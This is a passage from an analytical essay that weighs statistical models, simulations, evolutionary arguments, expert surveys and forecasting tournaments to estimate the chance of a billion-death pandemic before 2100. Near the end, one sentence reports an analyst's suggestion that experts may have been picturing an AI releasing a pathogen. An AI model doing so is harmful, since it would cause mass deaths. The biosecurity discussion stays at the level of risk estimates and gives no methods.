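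The shape of the tail is a bigger problem, because a curve that dropped to zero just above the intensity of 1918 would fit the same history about equally well. Among the 395 epidemics, the fitted curve predicts about 1.4 as intense as 1918, and the record has one. It predicts about 0.5 at 24 deaths per thousand per year, and the record has none. If the curve is right, there was about a 60% chance of seeing none, so the absence hardly tests it.

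In the same conference abstract, which predates the correction, Marani and colleagues extended their curve much further and estimated that a pandemic would kill most of humanity at least once every 12,000 years, assuming that a vaccine or treatment would take a year. If the same error affected both results, the correction would lengthen the interval to perhaps 26,000 years. Both estimates come from a curve whose highest data point is a pandemic that killed less than 2% of humanity.

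Glennerster and colleagues used the same curve to estimate how much the world should spend on vaccine factories, but their main calculation cuts it off at 17.8 deaths per thousand people per year, the intensity of 1918 if that pandemic killed 100 million people. A billion deaths in five years is above this limit, so it gets a probability of zero. They warn that a power law must become less accurate as deaths approach the whole population, and that small changes in the tail have large effects on expected losses. They chose the limit to keep their estimates of losses conservative, and they also tried halving it, doubling it and removing it, so the zero is not evidence that such a pandemic can't happen. The probability depends heavily on where the curve is cut off, which the data can't determine.

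### Fitting the largest epidemics alone

Another approach is to study only the large epidemics. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) listed 72 epidemics that each killed at least a thousand people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that Dutch engineers use to set the height of dykes. They argue that rare disasters provide most of the useful information, and that planners who look at average outcomes will badly underestimate the risk.

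Their data seemed to imply an infinite average death toll. In a sample from a distribution that fat-tailed, the running average never settles, because sooner or later a new event outweighs everything before it. An infinite average is impossible for epidemics, since no disease can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale before fitting the curve. They replaced each death toll Y with

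Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

where L is the smallest toll considered and H is the world population, 7.7 billion in 2020. For ordinary epidemics the change is tiny: the Black Death goes from 137.5 to 138.7 million. A billion deaths becomes 1.07 billion, and as Y approaches the whole population, Z grows without limit. They could fit an unlimited curve to Z, then convert the results back into death tolls that never exceed H.

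They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 25 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths and found a shape parameter of 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. This implies a fatter tail than Marani and colleagues' 1.40, though the difference is well within the error. The fitted curve gives an average toll of 20.1 million for epidemics above 200,000 deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data, because it allows for disasters larger than any that have happened. The shape parameter stayed above 1 when they altered every toll at random by up to 20% or removed up to seven epidemics.

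The paper gives no probability for a billion deaths, but its parameters imply one. Under those parameters, about 1.1% of epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people would kill a billion. Seven epidemics on the paper's list began after 1900 and killed more than 200,000 people, using the later death toll for COVID-19. At that pace, there will be about four more before 2100, and the chance that at least one of them kills a billion people is about 4%. If the scale parameter stays the same, the chance is under 1% when the shape parameter is one standard error lower and about 11% when it is one standard error higher.

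Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and questioned whether their death tolls follow a power law. The alternative was a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve. Its tail is also long, but on a log-log graph it bends gradually downwards, while a power law is a straight line. Over the range of past epidemics, the two curves differ by less than the uncertainty in the data.

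Corral simulated sets of 72 epidemics from the log-normal curve and put them through the tests that Cirillo and Taleb had used. The results looked just like those for the real epidemics, although the simulated ones came from a distribution with no power-law tail. A more formal test favored the power law for the 21 largest epidemics and the log-normal once smaller ones were included, but it gave the same pattern for the simulated data. The power-law exponent also rose with epidemic size, from 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000 and more than 1 for the very largest. Under a true power law it should stay roughly constant, whereas a rising exponent means that the tail gets thinner further out.

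The power-law and log-normal curves differ widely at a billion deaths. With Corral's parameters, 1.7% of epidemics that kill at least a thousand people would reach a billion deaths under the power law, compared with 0.25% under the log-normal. The next table applies three published fits to the same expected number of epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths by 2100, which is about four.

| Curve fitted to the 72 epidemics | Share of epidemics above 200,000 deaths that reach a billion | Chance from 2027 through 2099 |
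|---|---|---|
| Power law from 33,000 deaths (Corral) | 5.3% | 19% |
| Generalized Pareto with capped total (Cirillo and Taleb) | 1.1% | 4% |
| Log-normal (Corral) | 0.7% | 3% |

The 19% estimate is the least believable of the three because it applies an exponent from fairly small epidemics to larger ones, where the data suggest a steeper fall. All three estimates are somewhat too high for a five-year test because the list gives total deaths, and some of its epidemics, such as HIV/AIDS, lasted for decades.

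The list is also weak. Much of it comes from an online encyclopedia, and between 735 and 1485 it contains only one epidemic, the Black Death. Corral found that it was missing ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people, and suspected that as many were missing for other countries. Cirillo and Taleb's test of removing epidemics at random can't correct for this, because the epidemics missing from the historical record are mostly small or poorly documented.

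Whether a model is fitted to deaths or to shares of humanity killed also makes a large difference. Cirillo and Taleb say their conclusions hold either way, and the tail looks fat in both cases, but Corral's log-normal fit to shares implies that 2.7% of listed epidemics would kill 12% of humanity, compared with 0.25% from the fit to deaths. The fit to shares mostly reflects two doubtful figures in the list, which has the Justinianic plague killing 29% of the world's people and the Black Death 35%, several times what most current estimates support.

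Corral does think a fat tail is reasonable in theory. In the simplest model of contagion, an outbreak dies out early if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, and grows until it runs out of people to infect if the average is more than one. If the average is exactly one, outbreak sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5. Governments and citizens tend to push a growing epidemic towards that point by taking precautions when deaths rise and relaxing them when deaths fall. This plausibly explains why epidemics vary so much in size, but it is less helpful for a disease that kills a billion people, which would have to keep spreading despite those precautions for a long time.

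Even a log-normal tail can give a very large expected death toll. In 2020, when COVID-19 had killed about a million people, Corral calculated its expected final toll as a mathematical exercise. Past epidemics that had reached a million deaths killed 21 million people on average, while the log-normal gave an expected toll of 109 million and the power law gave an infinite one. The simple average was closest to later estimates of excess deaths from COVID-19, but one case can't show that it is the best method.

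### The sixteenth century and the cut-off

Marani and colleagues' dataset goes back to 1500, but their fit starts in 1600, so it misses the epidemics that followed European contact with the Americas. Grilo (2024), in *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, used the whole period from 1500 to 2023. Grilo spread each epidemic's deaths evenly over its duration, added up the deaths for each year, and divided by the world population. Grilo then fitted power laws, first to all 524 years and then to smaller and smaller sets of the worst years, down to the worst two.

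The estimated yearly chance of human extinction varies widely with how many years of the same history the fit includes. It is about 0.02% when the tail starts at years in which 0.2% of humanity died, and 0.08% when it starts at 1.3%. A fit to the two worst years alone gives a number with 33 zeros after the decimal point, but Grilo rightly considers two years too small a sample to trust. Grilo concluded only that past deaths can't rule out extinction by pandemic, and in a later comment guessed that the real yearly risk from natural pandemics is below one in ten billion.

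The worst years in the analysis are 1519 and 1520, when epidemics killed more than 10% of humanity each year, followed by 1545 to 1548, with more than 7% each year. These figures are very hard to believe. Grilo assumed that old records miss most deaths and, lacking a better correction, borrowed one from an earlier analysis of wars, in which records capture 4% of deaths in 1400 and 10% in 1700. This correction multiplies the recorded toll for 1520 by about 16. With some 460 million people alive, the deaths in 1519 and 1520 would total about 94 million. Some of these deaths were in China and Europe, but Koch and colleagues' central estimate for the whole population of the Americas in 1492 is only 60.5 million. Old records are also more likely to omit small epidemics than to undercount deaths in the famous ones sixteenfold.

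In a comment on *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, a reader named Jeff argued that including the first-contact epidemics of the 1500s overstates today's risk from natural pandemics, and Grilo agreed. In the historical record, the share of humanity killed by epidemics did halve about every 65 years, but part of that decline comes from the same inflated early figures.

Another commenter, Joshua, had fitted the same dataset differently and found that a truncated power law worked well. This is a power law multiplied by a factor that shrinks quickly beyond some cut-off, so moderately large epidemics follow the usual pattern but enormous ones are much rarer. Joshua found that without the cut-off, the curve predicted more pandemics on the scale of 1918 and COVID-19 than had happened. Marani and colleagues' published parameters predict 1.4 pandemics at the level of 1918, compared with one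 observed. That excess is small, so the evidence for a cut-off is suggestive at best.

A cut-off would still lower the estimate considerably. Suppose the extra factor is e^(−i/c), where c is the intensity at which the cut-off begins to matter, and the curve keeps its present value at the intensity of 1918. If c is 17.8 deaths per thousand per year, the limit that Glennerster and colleagues used, the 3% chance of a billion deaths over five years drops to about 1%. If c is 5.7, the intensity of 1918 itself, it drops to about 0.1%. Both values of c are only illustrations, but either curve would be hard to distinguish from one with no cut-off using existing data.

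Joshua also objected that Grilo's method looks at single years, while the worst pandemics last several. Grilo replied that extinction is easiest to define by the share of people who die in one year, because a disease could kill 1% of people annually for a century while births kept the population steady. That is a fair defence for extinction, but a threshold of a billion deaths in five years requires adding together the deaths that the same pandemic causes in neighbouring years.

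### What the fitted curves leave out

Better records would improve estimates for ordinary epidemics more than for extreme ones. Badker, Kipperman and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing a global human epidemic database using open-source digital biosurveillance*, assembled official reports on more than 3,300 outbreaks of over 170 pathogens, most of them between 1963 and 2023. Their database is far more complete than any list going back to 1600, and it could replace the seven epidemics behind the present-day rate with a much larger count. But sixty years is too short to show how severe a once-in-a-thousand-years epidemic would be, and the worst pandemics of that period killed well under 1% of humanity.

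Recent work on superspreading, in which a few patients infect dozens of others and most infect nobody, has the same limitation. *From Stochastic Shocks to Macroscopic Tails* (2026) models this pattern. In the 2015 MERS outbreak one patient infected 80 people, which has practically no chance of happening under the standard model and a small but visible chance under the new one. The comparison was inconclusive for SARS and for COVID-19 in Hong Kong. A fat tail in the number of people one patient infects doesn't directly imply a fat tail in total deaths. Corral notes that extreme superspreading would, surprisingly, make the tail of epidemic sizes thinner than in the simplest model.

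These curves barely account for modern medicine. Marani and colleagues' severity curve uses only epidemics from before 1946, when most of the world had no antibiotics, no intensive care and few vaccines. Medicine affects the estimate only through the smaller number of epidemics since 2000, which assumes that it prevents some outbreaks but leaves the rest as deadly as they would have been in 1700. If medicine also makes the remaining epidemics milder, the 1% to 3% estimate is too high. The estimate could be too low if medicine mainly stops small, treatable epidemics, because the remaining ones would then be more severe on average than those before 1946.

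The estimate agrees with the 2% to 3% from counting pandemics over 2,000 years. This agreement is some evidence for both estimates because the two methods use largely different data. The count depends mostly on the Black Death, which is not in Marani and colleagues' data. However, both results describe only natural disease. No epidemic in either record came from an engineered pathogen, and Jeff considered human-made pandemics the larger worry. A forecaster who accepts about 3% for natural pandemics and gives 10% for a billion-death pandemic before 2100 therefore attributes at least seven percentage points to engineered pathogens or to natural risks that history does not reflect.

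## Simulated pandemics and biological limits on deaths

Analysts can extend a curve to a billion deaths without specifying what kind of disease would kill that many people. To simulate a pandemic, they have to specify how easily the disease spreads, what share of infected people it kills, and how soon governments and vaccine makers respond.

The method comes from insurance. A city's records may include only two or three serious earthquakes, too few to price a policy, so modellers simulate thousands of plausible ones and count how often the damage exceeds each level.

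### A hundred thousand versions of next year

*Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, describes the most detailed published simulations of disease outbreaks. It is a chapter in the World Bank's *Disease Control Priorities* series. The 4.2% yearly chance of ten million deaths that the Center for Global Development published comes from the same simulations. They cover new strains of influenza, new coronaviruses and, separately, haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola.

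Each simulated outbreak begins with one infected person, usually in a region where animal viruses are likely to cross to humans. The model draws the properties of the disease at random from ranges that fit past outbreaks. One such property is the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects while nobody is immune. The model then follows the infection day by day through thousands of local populations as flights and commuters carry it between them. Governments react after a delay that depends on how well prepared each country is, and some runs include a vaccine. A run ends when nobody is still infected.

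Madhav and colleagues simulated next year 100,000 times in this way. In nine out of ten simulations, influenza and coronavirus outbreaks killed no more than about 1,400 people. They ranked the simulated years by deaths. Only 0.1% of the years had a toll at least as high as the 100th worst, so that toll has an exceedance probability of 0.1%, which they call a one-in-1,000-year event.

| Average interval | Chance in any year | Deaths worldwide, at least |
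|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 2% | 35 million |
| 100 years | 1% | 68 million |
| 200 years | 0.5% | 110 million |
| 500 years | 0.2% | 170 million |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 220 million (190 to 300 million) |

The simulations average 2.5 million deaths a year, mostly from a few enormous events. Outbreaks that kill more than 50 million people make up 1.4% of all outbreaks but cause 68% of the deaths.

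The published results stop at the 1,000-year event and do not include a billion deaths, but other figures in the chapter limit how likely that toll can be. Events with more than 200 million deaths kill 330 million people on average and account for an average of 450,000 deaths a year, so they must occur about once every 730 years. At most one in six of them could kill a billion people without raising the average above 330 million, even if all the others killed only 200 million. This puts the chance of a billion-death pandemic from 2027 through 2099 at no more than about 1.6%.

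The simulated chance is probably much lower than that. The 1,000-year event kills 29% more people than the 500-year event and is half as likely. If the probability kept halving with each 29% rise in deaths, the chance of a billion deaths before 2100 would be about 0.1%.

That is far below the 1% to 3% from Marani and colleagues' curve, even though the simulations produce pandemics like 1918 more often. A pandemic as deadly as 1918, by Marani and colleagues' figure for its death toll, occurs about once in 270 years in the simulations and once in 877 years on the fitted curve.

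Madhav and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound. The estimates leave out bacteria, insect-borne diseases, laboratory accidents, deliberate attacks and pathogens unknown to science, a group that once included HIV. The published ranges reflect only chance variation among the simulated years. Madhav and colleagues also warn that their assumptions about behaviour might not hold in a massive pandemic, when drastic quarantines could save many people or a collapse of society could kill far more.

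*How might probability inform policy on pandemics?* (Cheney, 2021) reports that Metabiota, a company Madhav then ran, had earlier used a database of 2,600 outbreaks to estimate a 2.5% to 3.3% yearly chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19. The World Bank chapter gives 2% to 3%, but the agreement is weak evidence because several of the same people worked on both. The historian Guillaume Lachenal told Cheney that countries rated as well prepared had more COVID-19 cases and deaths than their scores predicted. The later simulations use a similar score to set how quickly each country reacts. Outsiders can't check how much this matters, because the model code is proprietary.

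### How contagious and how deadly

In any model, the death toll is the number of people infected multiplied by the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die. To kill a billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, a disease that infected everyone would need a fatality rate of about 12%, and one that infected fewer people would need a higher rate.

Epidemiologists have a standard equation for the share of people a disease infects if nobody takes precautions:

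z = 1 − e^(−R × z)

Here z is the share of the population infected by the end and R is the reproduction number. Over the whole outbreak, each person has on average R × z contacts that would infect them. If those contacts fall at random, the chance of avoiding all of them is e^(−R × z), and everyone else is infected. Since z is on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trying values. For R = 2, a guess of 0.8 gives 1 − e^(−1.6) ≈ 0.80, so about 80% of people catch the disease.

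| Reproduction number | Share infected without precautions | Fatality rate needed for a billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 21% |
| 2 | 80% | 15% |
| 3 | 94% | 13% |

A disease with a reproduction number above 2 already infects most people, so making it more contagious only slightly lowers the fatality rate needed to kill a billion. Precautions make a larger difference. If they limit infections to half the population, the disease must kill 24% of the people it infects, and if they limit infections to a quarter, it must kill 49%. Uneven contact between people also lowers the share infected, while repeat infections over five years would give people more chances to die.

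A common estimate is that about a third of the world caught the 1918 influenza. It killed 1% to 5.4% of humanity, so if that estimate is right, 3% to 16% of those infected died. A disease that infected the same share of people today would have to kill 37% of them to cause a billion deaths. COVID-19 has killed about 0.3% of humanity, and most people have now had it, so its average fatality rate was well under 1%, partly because many people were vaccinated before they caught it.

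The technical annexes to the World Bank volume *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response* describe a simulated pandemic with a reproduction number of 1.7 and a fatality rate of 4.5%. In the simulation, a vaccine arrived about eleven months after detection, and the disease infected 1.8 billion people and killed 83 million. A billion deaths from that many infections would require a fatality rate of 56%.

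No simulated influenza virus or SARS-like coronavirus can be that deadly, because the modellers capped the fatality rate at 29% for influenza and 24% for SARS-like coronaviruses. They also made rates near the caps very rare. Before adjustments for age and country, their published distribution implies that about one influenza pandemic in 23,000 has a fatality rate of 15% or more, and 100,000 simulated years contain only about 3,300 influenza pandemics. The same 100,000 years contain about 11,000 outbreaks of SARS-like viruses. About nine of those outbreaks would be deadly enough, and one or two of the nine would also have a reproduction number of at least 2 if the model draws fatality rate and reproduction number independently. The tiny chance of a billion deaths therefore depends heavily on the modellers' assumption about how deadly a contagious virus can be.

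### Why the deadliest diseases tend to spread less

Evolutionary theory partly supports that assumption. A pathogen persists only by infecting new people, and patients who are dead or too ill to get up infect fewer of them. If patients infect 0.4 people a day and stay infectious for five days, the reproduction number is 2. A strain that kills them after two days has a reproduction number of 0.8 and dies out. To spread as well as the milder strain, it would have to infect people two and a half times as fast. Some deadlier strains do spread faster because they multiply more in the body, so selection tends to favour intermediate severity over harmlessness.

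The simulation inputs fit this pattern. MERS-like coronaviruses kill 30% to 40% of the people they infect in the model, but their reproduction number is only 0.5 to 0.9, so every outbreak fades. Haemorrhagic fevers are also very deadly, but they spread mostly by direct contact. The one-in-1,000-year haemorrhagic fever event kills 2.5 million people in sub-Saharan Africa, where most of the risk is, compared with 220 million worldwide for influenza and coronaviruses.

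There are exceptions, because selection favors pathogens that spread well, whether or not their hosts survive afterwards. If people pass a disease on before they feel seriously ill, their later deaths do little to slow its spread. HIV spread this way, since untreated patients stayed infectious for years before they died. Selection also takes time. A virus that has just crossed from animals has not had time to adapt to humans, and hundreds of millions of people could die before a milder strain replaced it.

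*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) lists cases in which disease destroyed almost a whole population. After European contact, the Massachusett people lost 86% of their population, the Quiripi-Unquachog 95% and the Western Abenaki 98%. Several new diseases arrived together, as elsewhere in the Americas, so these cases don't show that a single disease can kill such a large share of a population. Disease has also driven some amphibian species and one mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island, to extinction.

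The trade-off is a good reason to doubt that a natural disease could kill nearly everyone, but a weaker reason to rule out a fatality rate of 15%. The SARS virus of 2003 killed roughly a tenth of its known patients. Madhav and colleagues recount how one guest at a Hong Kong hotel infected ten others, six of whom took international flights. Outbreaks followed within days in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. Health workers stopped SARS largely because patients were most infectious after they had become visibly ill. A virus about one and a half times as deadly, and infectious a few days earlier, would have been in the range needed to kill a billion people.

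### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the length of time humanity has survived to limit the plausible yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. If that risk were a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years would be e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so they treat higher risks as practically impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, and they think the true risk is probably lower still. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000.

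This calculation may be biased because only survivors can do it. If science takes 200,000 years to develop, any species that dates its own fossils will find a long history, however dangerous its world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias. When science could develop early by chance, the bias changed their limits by less than a factor of two, because in a very dangerous world most of the few species that survived to develop science would have done so early and would find short histories. The bias became severe only when early science was virtually impossible. They consider that implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

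The argument is sound for extinction, but it hardly limits the chance of losing 12% of humanity, because a species can survive such losses repeatedly. A population growing at 0.05% a year makes up a 12% loss in about 250 years. If one in every thousand pandemics of that severity led to extinction, an extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 a year would be compatible with one such pandemic every 87 years, or a 57% chance of at least one before 2100. The written record of the past 2,000 years is much stronger evidence about the chance of such a pandemic than this argument is.

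The limit also applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. For most of those 200,000 years, people lived in small, scattered groups, so a disease could die out in one group before reaching another. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that modern travel could turn a local disease into a global one. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that modern civilisation has weaknesses that early humans didn't have. They still consider it very unlikely that a natural pandemic would be the main cause of extinction, and know of no credible account of how this would happen.

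### Disputes over the natural risk

In *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, Manheim (2018) criticises earlier analyses for treating the near absence of enormous pandemics as proof that they are rare. Historical data have selection biases, and the causes of pandemics change over time, so Manheim thinks the probability is much more uncertain than those analyses suggest.

The risk could be lower or higher than the record implies, but this uncertainty tends to raise the overall estimate when the starting figure is small. Someone might be 90% sure that the chance before 2100 is 1%, and think there is a 10% probability that modern conditions have raised it to 10%. Their overall estimate should be 1.9%, nearly double the figure they consider most likely. Manheim's criticism is therefore a reason to be wary of the 0.1% from extending the simulations, because that calculation treats one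 set of assumptions as certain.

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is about existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Ord thinks extinction by natural disease is unlikely, given the fossil record, so most of the natural risk, which he puts at 1 in 10,000 by 2100, would come from permanent collapse. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, replies that Ord gives no real argument for that number. Ord concedes that medieval societies recovered after plague killed 25% to 50% of a region's people. Thorstad adds that nobody would expect even one existential catastrophe if COVID-19 happened 10,000 times.

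Thorstad is right that Ord does little to support the figure, but the comparison with COVID-19 is poor. A reader replied that one should imagine 10,000 different natural pandemics and ask how many would kill most of the people they infected. The World Bank simulations are a rough version of this exercise. About one in 32 of their outbreaks with more than eight million deaths killed over 200 million people.

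Ord and Thorstad also disagree about an outcome much worse than a billion deaths. Evidence that societies recover from losing a quarter of their people should lower estimates of the chance of permanent collapse, but it doesn't tell us how often such losses occur. A forecaster could accept all of Thorstad's criticism of the 1 in 10,000 estimate and still give a billion-death pandemic a probability of a few per cent.

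### Why engineered pathogens could be different

The evolutionary trade-off limits what natural selection is likely to produce, but people who modify a pathogen could in principle give it a combination of traits that selection would have removed. Selection would act on the pathogen again once it spread, but perhaps too slowly to save many lives. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that some diseases kill nearly every untreated patient and others, such as chickenpox, infect over 95% of a population. They know of no disease that combines these extremes, but think that advances in biotechnology, which AI may speed up, could make one possible.

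Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated a 0.016% to 0.8% chance per year that research on potential pandemic pathogens starts a pandemic of any size, whether by accident or deliberate misuse. That comes to between 1% and 44% from 2027 through 2099. They started from a risk assessment of American laboratories, then scaled it up to include misuse and work in other countries. The assessment's scenarios for unmodified influenza reached at most 80 million deaths, though Millett and Snyder-Beattie also cite an estimate of up to a billion for a modified pathogen. At the top of their range, about one in sixty of these pandemics would have to kill a billion people to add one percentage point to the risk for the century, while at the bottom nearly all of them would.

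Critics doubt that anyone could cause mass death on purpose. Thorstad quotes a study by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who expect any real attack to involve a far from ideal pathogen and crude methods, and to kill far fewer people than popular scenarios suggest. Thorstad also quotes an expert who says the Soviet Union's programme, the largest ever, never produced a biological weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Few groups have wanted to kill people on a global scale. Ord says the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought the end of humanity, but Thorstad disputes this.

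Several of the usual reasons for doubt concern extinction and matter less here. A disease must reach remote islands and overcome rare genetic resistance to kill everyone, but it can kill a billion people even if seven people in eight survive. Weapons that fail on a battlefield are also a poor guide to contagious disease, because armies want quick, controllable effects. The technical difficulty is still a reason for doubt. Among influenza and coronavirus pandemics, only that of 1918 may have combined 15% fatality with a reproduction number of 2, and only on the worst estimates. Some older epidemics of other diseases were deadlier, but their victims had no modern medicine. Another reason for doubt is that people would probably stay at home, and governments close borders, well before a billion had died.

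The risk assessment lists 66 biological crimes and terrorist incidents between 1972 and 2015, which killed six people in total. Millett and Snyder-Beattie nevertheless assumed one attack a year and extrapolated from a power law for chemical and biological terrorism, under which an attack ten times as deadly is about a third as likely. Extending their formula to a billion deaths gives a chance of about 0.2% from 2027 through 2099. Their similar formula for biological warfare adds a little under 0.1%.

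The 0.3% figure is probably too high as an extrapolation from the past, because the formula treats every attack as killing at least one person, and nearly all the recorded ones killed nobody. But it could be far too low as a forecast, because it assumes that attackers in 2085 will have the same abilities as past attackers. Another reader objected to Thorstad that amateur biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than it was in 2023. Past attacks can't show whether it will be, but better tools would raise the risk only if someone able to use them also wanted to cause a pandemic, or caused one by accident.

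## Surveys, tournaments and forecasting platforms

Past epidemics are a poor guide to pathogens that nobody has built yet, so most published probabilities for engineered pandemics come from asking people what they expect. Conference guests, tournament participants and volunteers on a forecasting website have given probabilities from about 2% to about 15% for a pandemic, natural or engineered, that kills a billion people before 2100.

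### A conference survey from 2008

The highest and oldest figure comes from an informal survey of participants at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford in July 2008, which asked about disasters that might happen before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported these median answers for the deadliest single pandemic of each kind:

| Deadliest pandemic before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
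|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Natural | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

This survey is the source of the 10% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders spread over 92 years. If natural and engineered pandemics are independent, the estimates in the billion-death column imply a 14.5% chance of at least one such pandemic by 2100. About a fifth of that period has passed without one, and if the annual risk is constant, the chance for 2027 through 2099 is about 12%. The survey set no five-year limit on the deaths, so a disease that killed a billion people over several decades would also count.

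The survey's 60% estimate for a natural pandemic with a million deaths was almost certainly too low. Samotsvety counted four such pandemics in a hundred years, which would make another one before 2100 about 98% likely. COVID-19 passed a million deaths in 2020, about twelve years after the survey. The participants apparently didn't start from base rates, which is a reason to be wary of their answers about much rarer events.

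Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the results cautiously. They left out blank answers, which would push the medians up if some blanks meant zero, as they may have. They also mention the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. Attendees of a conference on global catastrophes can easily think of examples. The same participants gave a 10% chance that weapons based on molecular nanotechnology would kill a billion people, the same as for engineered pandemics.

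### The 2022 tournament

The XPT was a far more careful exercise. Between June and October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts worked on 59 questions about the long-term future. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed their forecasts in separate groups, later in mixed teams, and finally read what other teams had written. They could revise their forecasts after each stage, and they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

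Participants did not discuss the question closest to a billion deaths. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the organisers worried that written arguments about how a pathogen might kill a tenth of humanity could be dangerous, so they put that question in short surveys before and after the tournament and did not ask for reasons. In the tournament itself, participants debated pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity.

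| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen kills more than 1% of people within five years | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Natural pathogen kills more than 10% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 10% | 0.8% | 3% |

The 10% rows describe nearly the same event as a billion-death pandemic. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, adds the superforecasters' two medians to get 1.8%. The experts' two medians add up to just under 4%.

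Fourteen biorisk experts joined the tournament, eight of them graduate students, but only seven answered the final survey, compared with 73 superforecasters. The experts' 3% is the median of those seven answers, so one or two more could have changed it a lot. The organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. In the discussion below Williams's article, they agreed with a reader that their experts were probably more worried about extreme pandemics than people at an ordinary health security conference would be.

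The experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same probability of a natural pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. For an engineered pandemic that severe, the experts' probability was almost four times as high. The gap is much larger only for extinction by an engineered pathogen, to which the experts gave 1% and the superforecasters 0.01%. The two groups disagree mostly about whether an engineered pandemic could kill everyone, which matters less for estimating the chance of a billion deaths.

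### How far the forecasters moved from history

Only the 1% questions came with written reasons, so they are the best evidence of how participants thought. For natural pathogens, teams usually started from a base rate between 0.1% and 0.5% a year. The most common figure was 0.3% to 0.35%, which several teams noted would mean a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Most forecasters then went lower, mainly because of modern medicine, faster vaccines and better surveillance. The superforecasters' median was about a sixth of what the base rate implied, and the experts' was a little over a third.

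The essay *The Extinction Tournament* treats this as one of the easy questions, which both groups got right by starting at about 20% and allowing for medical progress. That seems generous, because their final forecasts differed by more than a factor of two. The superforecasters also cut their starting rate by much more than Cambeiro did, who roughly halved the base rate for a smaller pandemic to account for medicine and public health. COVID-19 killed about 0.3% of humanity despite vaccines and lockdowns, so a pandemic about three times as deadly would have reached the 1% threshold.

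The same two thresholds can be applied to the models from earlier sections. The results for the 1% threshold extend the earlier calculations.

| Natural pandemic before 2100 | Kills more than 1% of humanity | Kills a tenth of humanity or a billion people |
|---|---|---|
| XPT teams' base rates | 20–24% | none given |
| Marani and colleagues' fitted curve | 5–16% | 1–3% |
| World Bank simulations | about 40% | about 0.1%, at most 1.6% |
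| XPT superforecasters | 3.6% | 1% |
| XPT biorisk experts | 8.1% | 0.85% |

For a pandemic that kills 1% of humanity, the superforecasters give the lowest probability, less than a tenth of that from the simulations. Their probability for a billion deaths is in the middle of the range. Their forecasts therefore imply that pandemics that kill 1% of humanity are rare, but that more than one in four of them would kill at least ten times as many people. That share is about one in five under the fitted power law and about one in ten under the experts' median forecasts.

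This could be justified if modern medicine stops most pandemics well before they kill 80 million people, so that the few that get that far are the ones it can't stop at all. But people who didn't have to give reasons may also have written 1% to mean "unlikely". The superforecasters' medians weakly support the second explanation. They imply that a pandemic that kills 1% of humanity is slightly more likely to go on to kill 10% if the pathogen is natural than if it is engineered, while nearly every argument about evolution and biotechnology supports the opposite conclusion.

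Most teams thought that better technology would let more people engineer dangerous pathogens. They disagreed about how hard it is to build a virus that is both lethal and contagious enough, and about whether anyone would use it. Many doubted that a state would want a weapon it couldn't aim. Others replied that a country without nuclear weapons might want such a virus as a deterrent, or that a group might want to kill indiscriminately.

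The experts' answers on these pathways are hard to reconcile with their headline forecasts. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing at least 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for states and for other groups. Yet they gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, by the same date. Laboratory accidents could explain the difference, but the experts expected only 0.5 escapes with over a thousand deaths by 2050, so about one in six of those escapes would have to kill 80 million people. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall forecasts with the pathways, or may have been thinking of other pathways, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. Few experts answered some of these questions, so the two medians may also come from different people.

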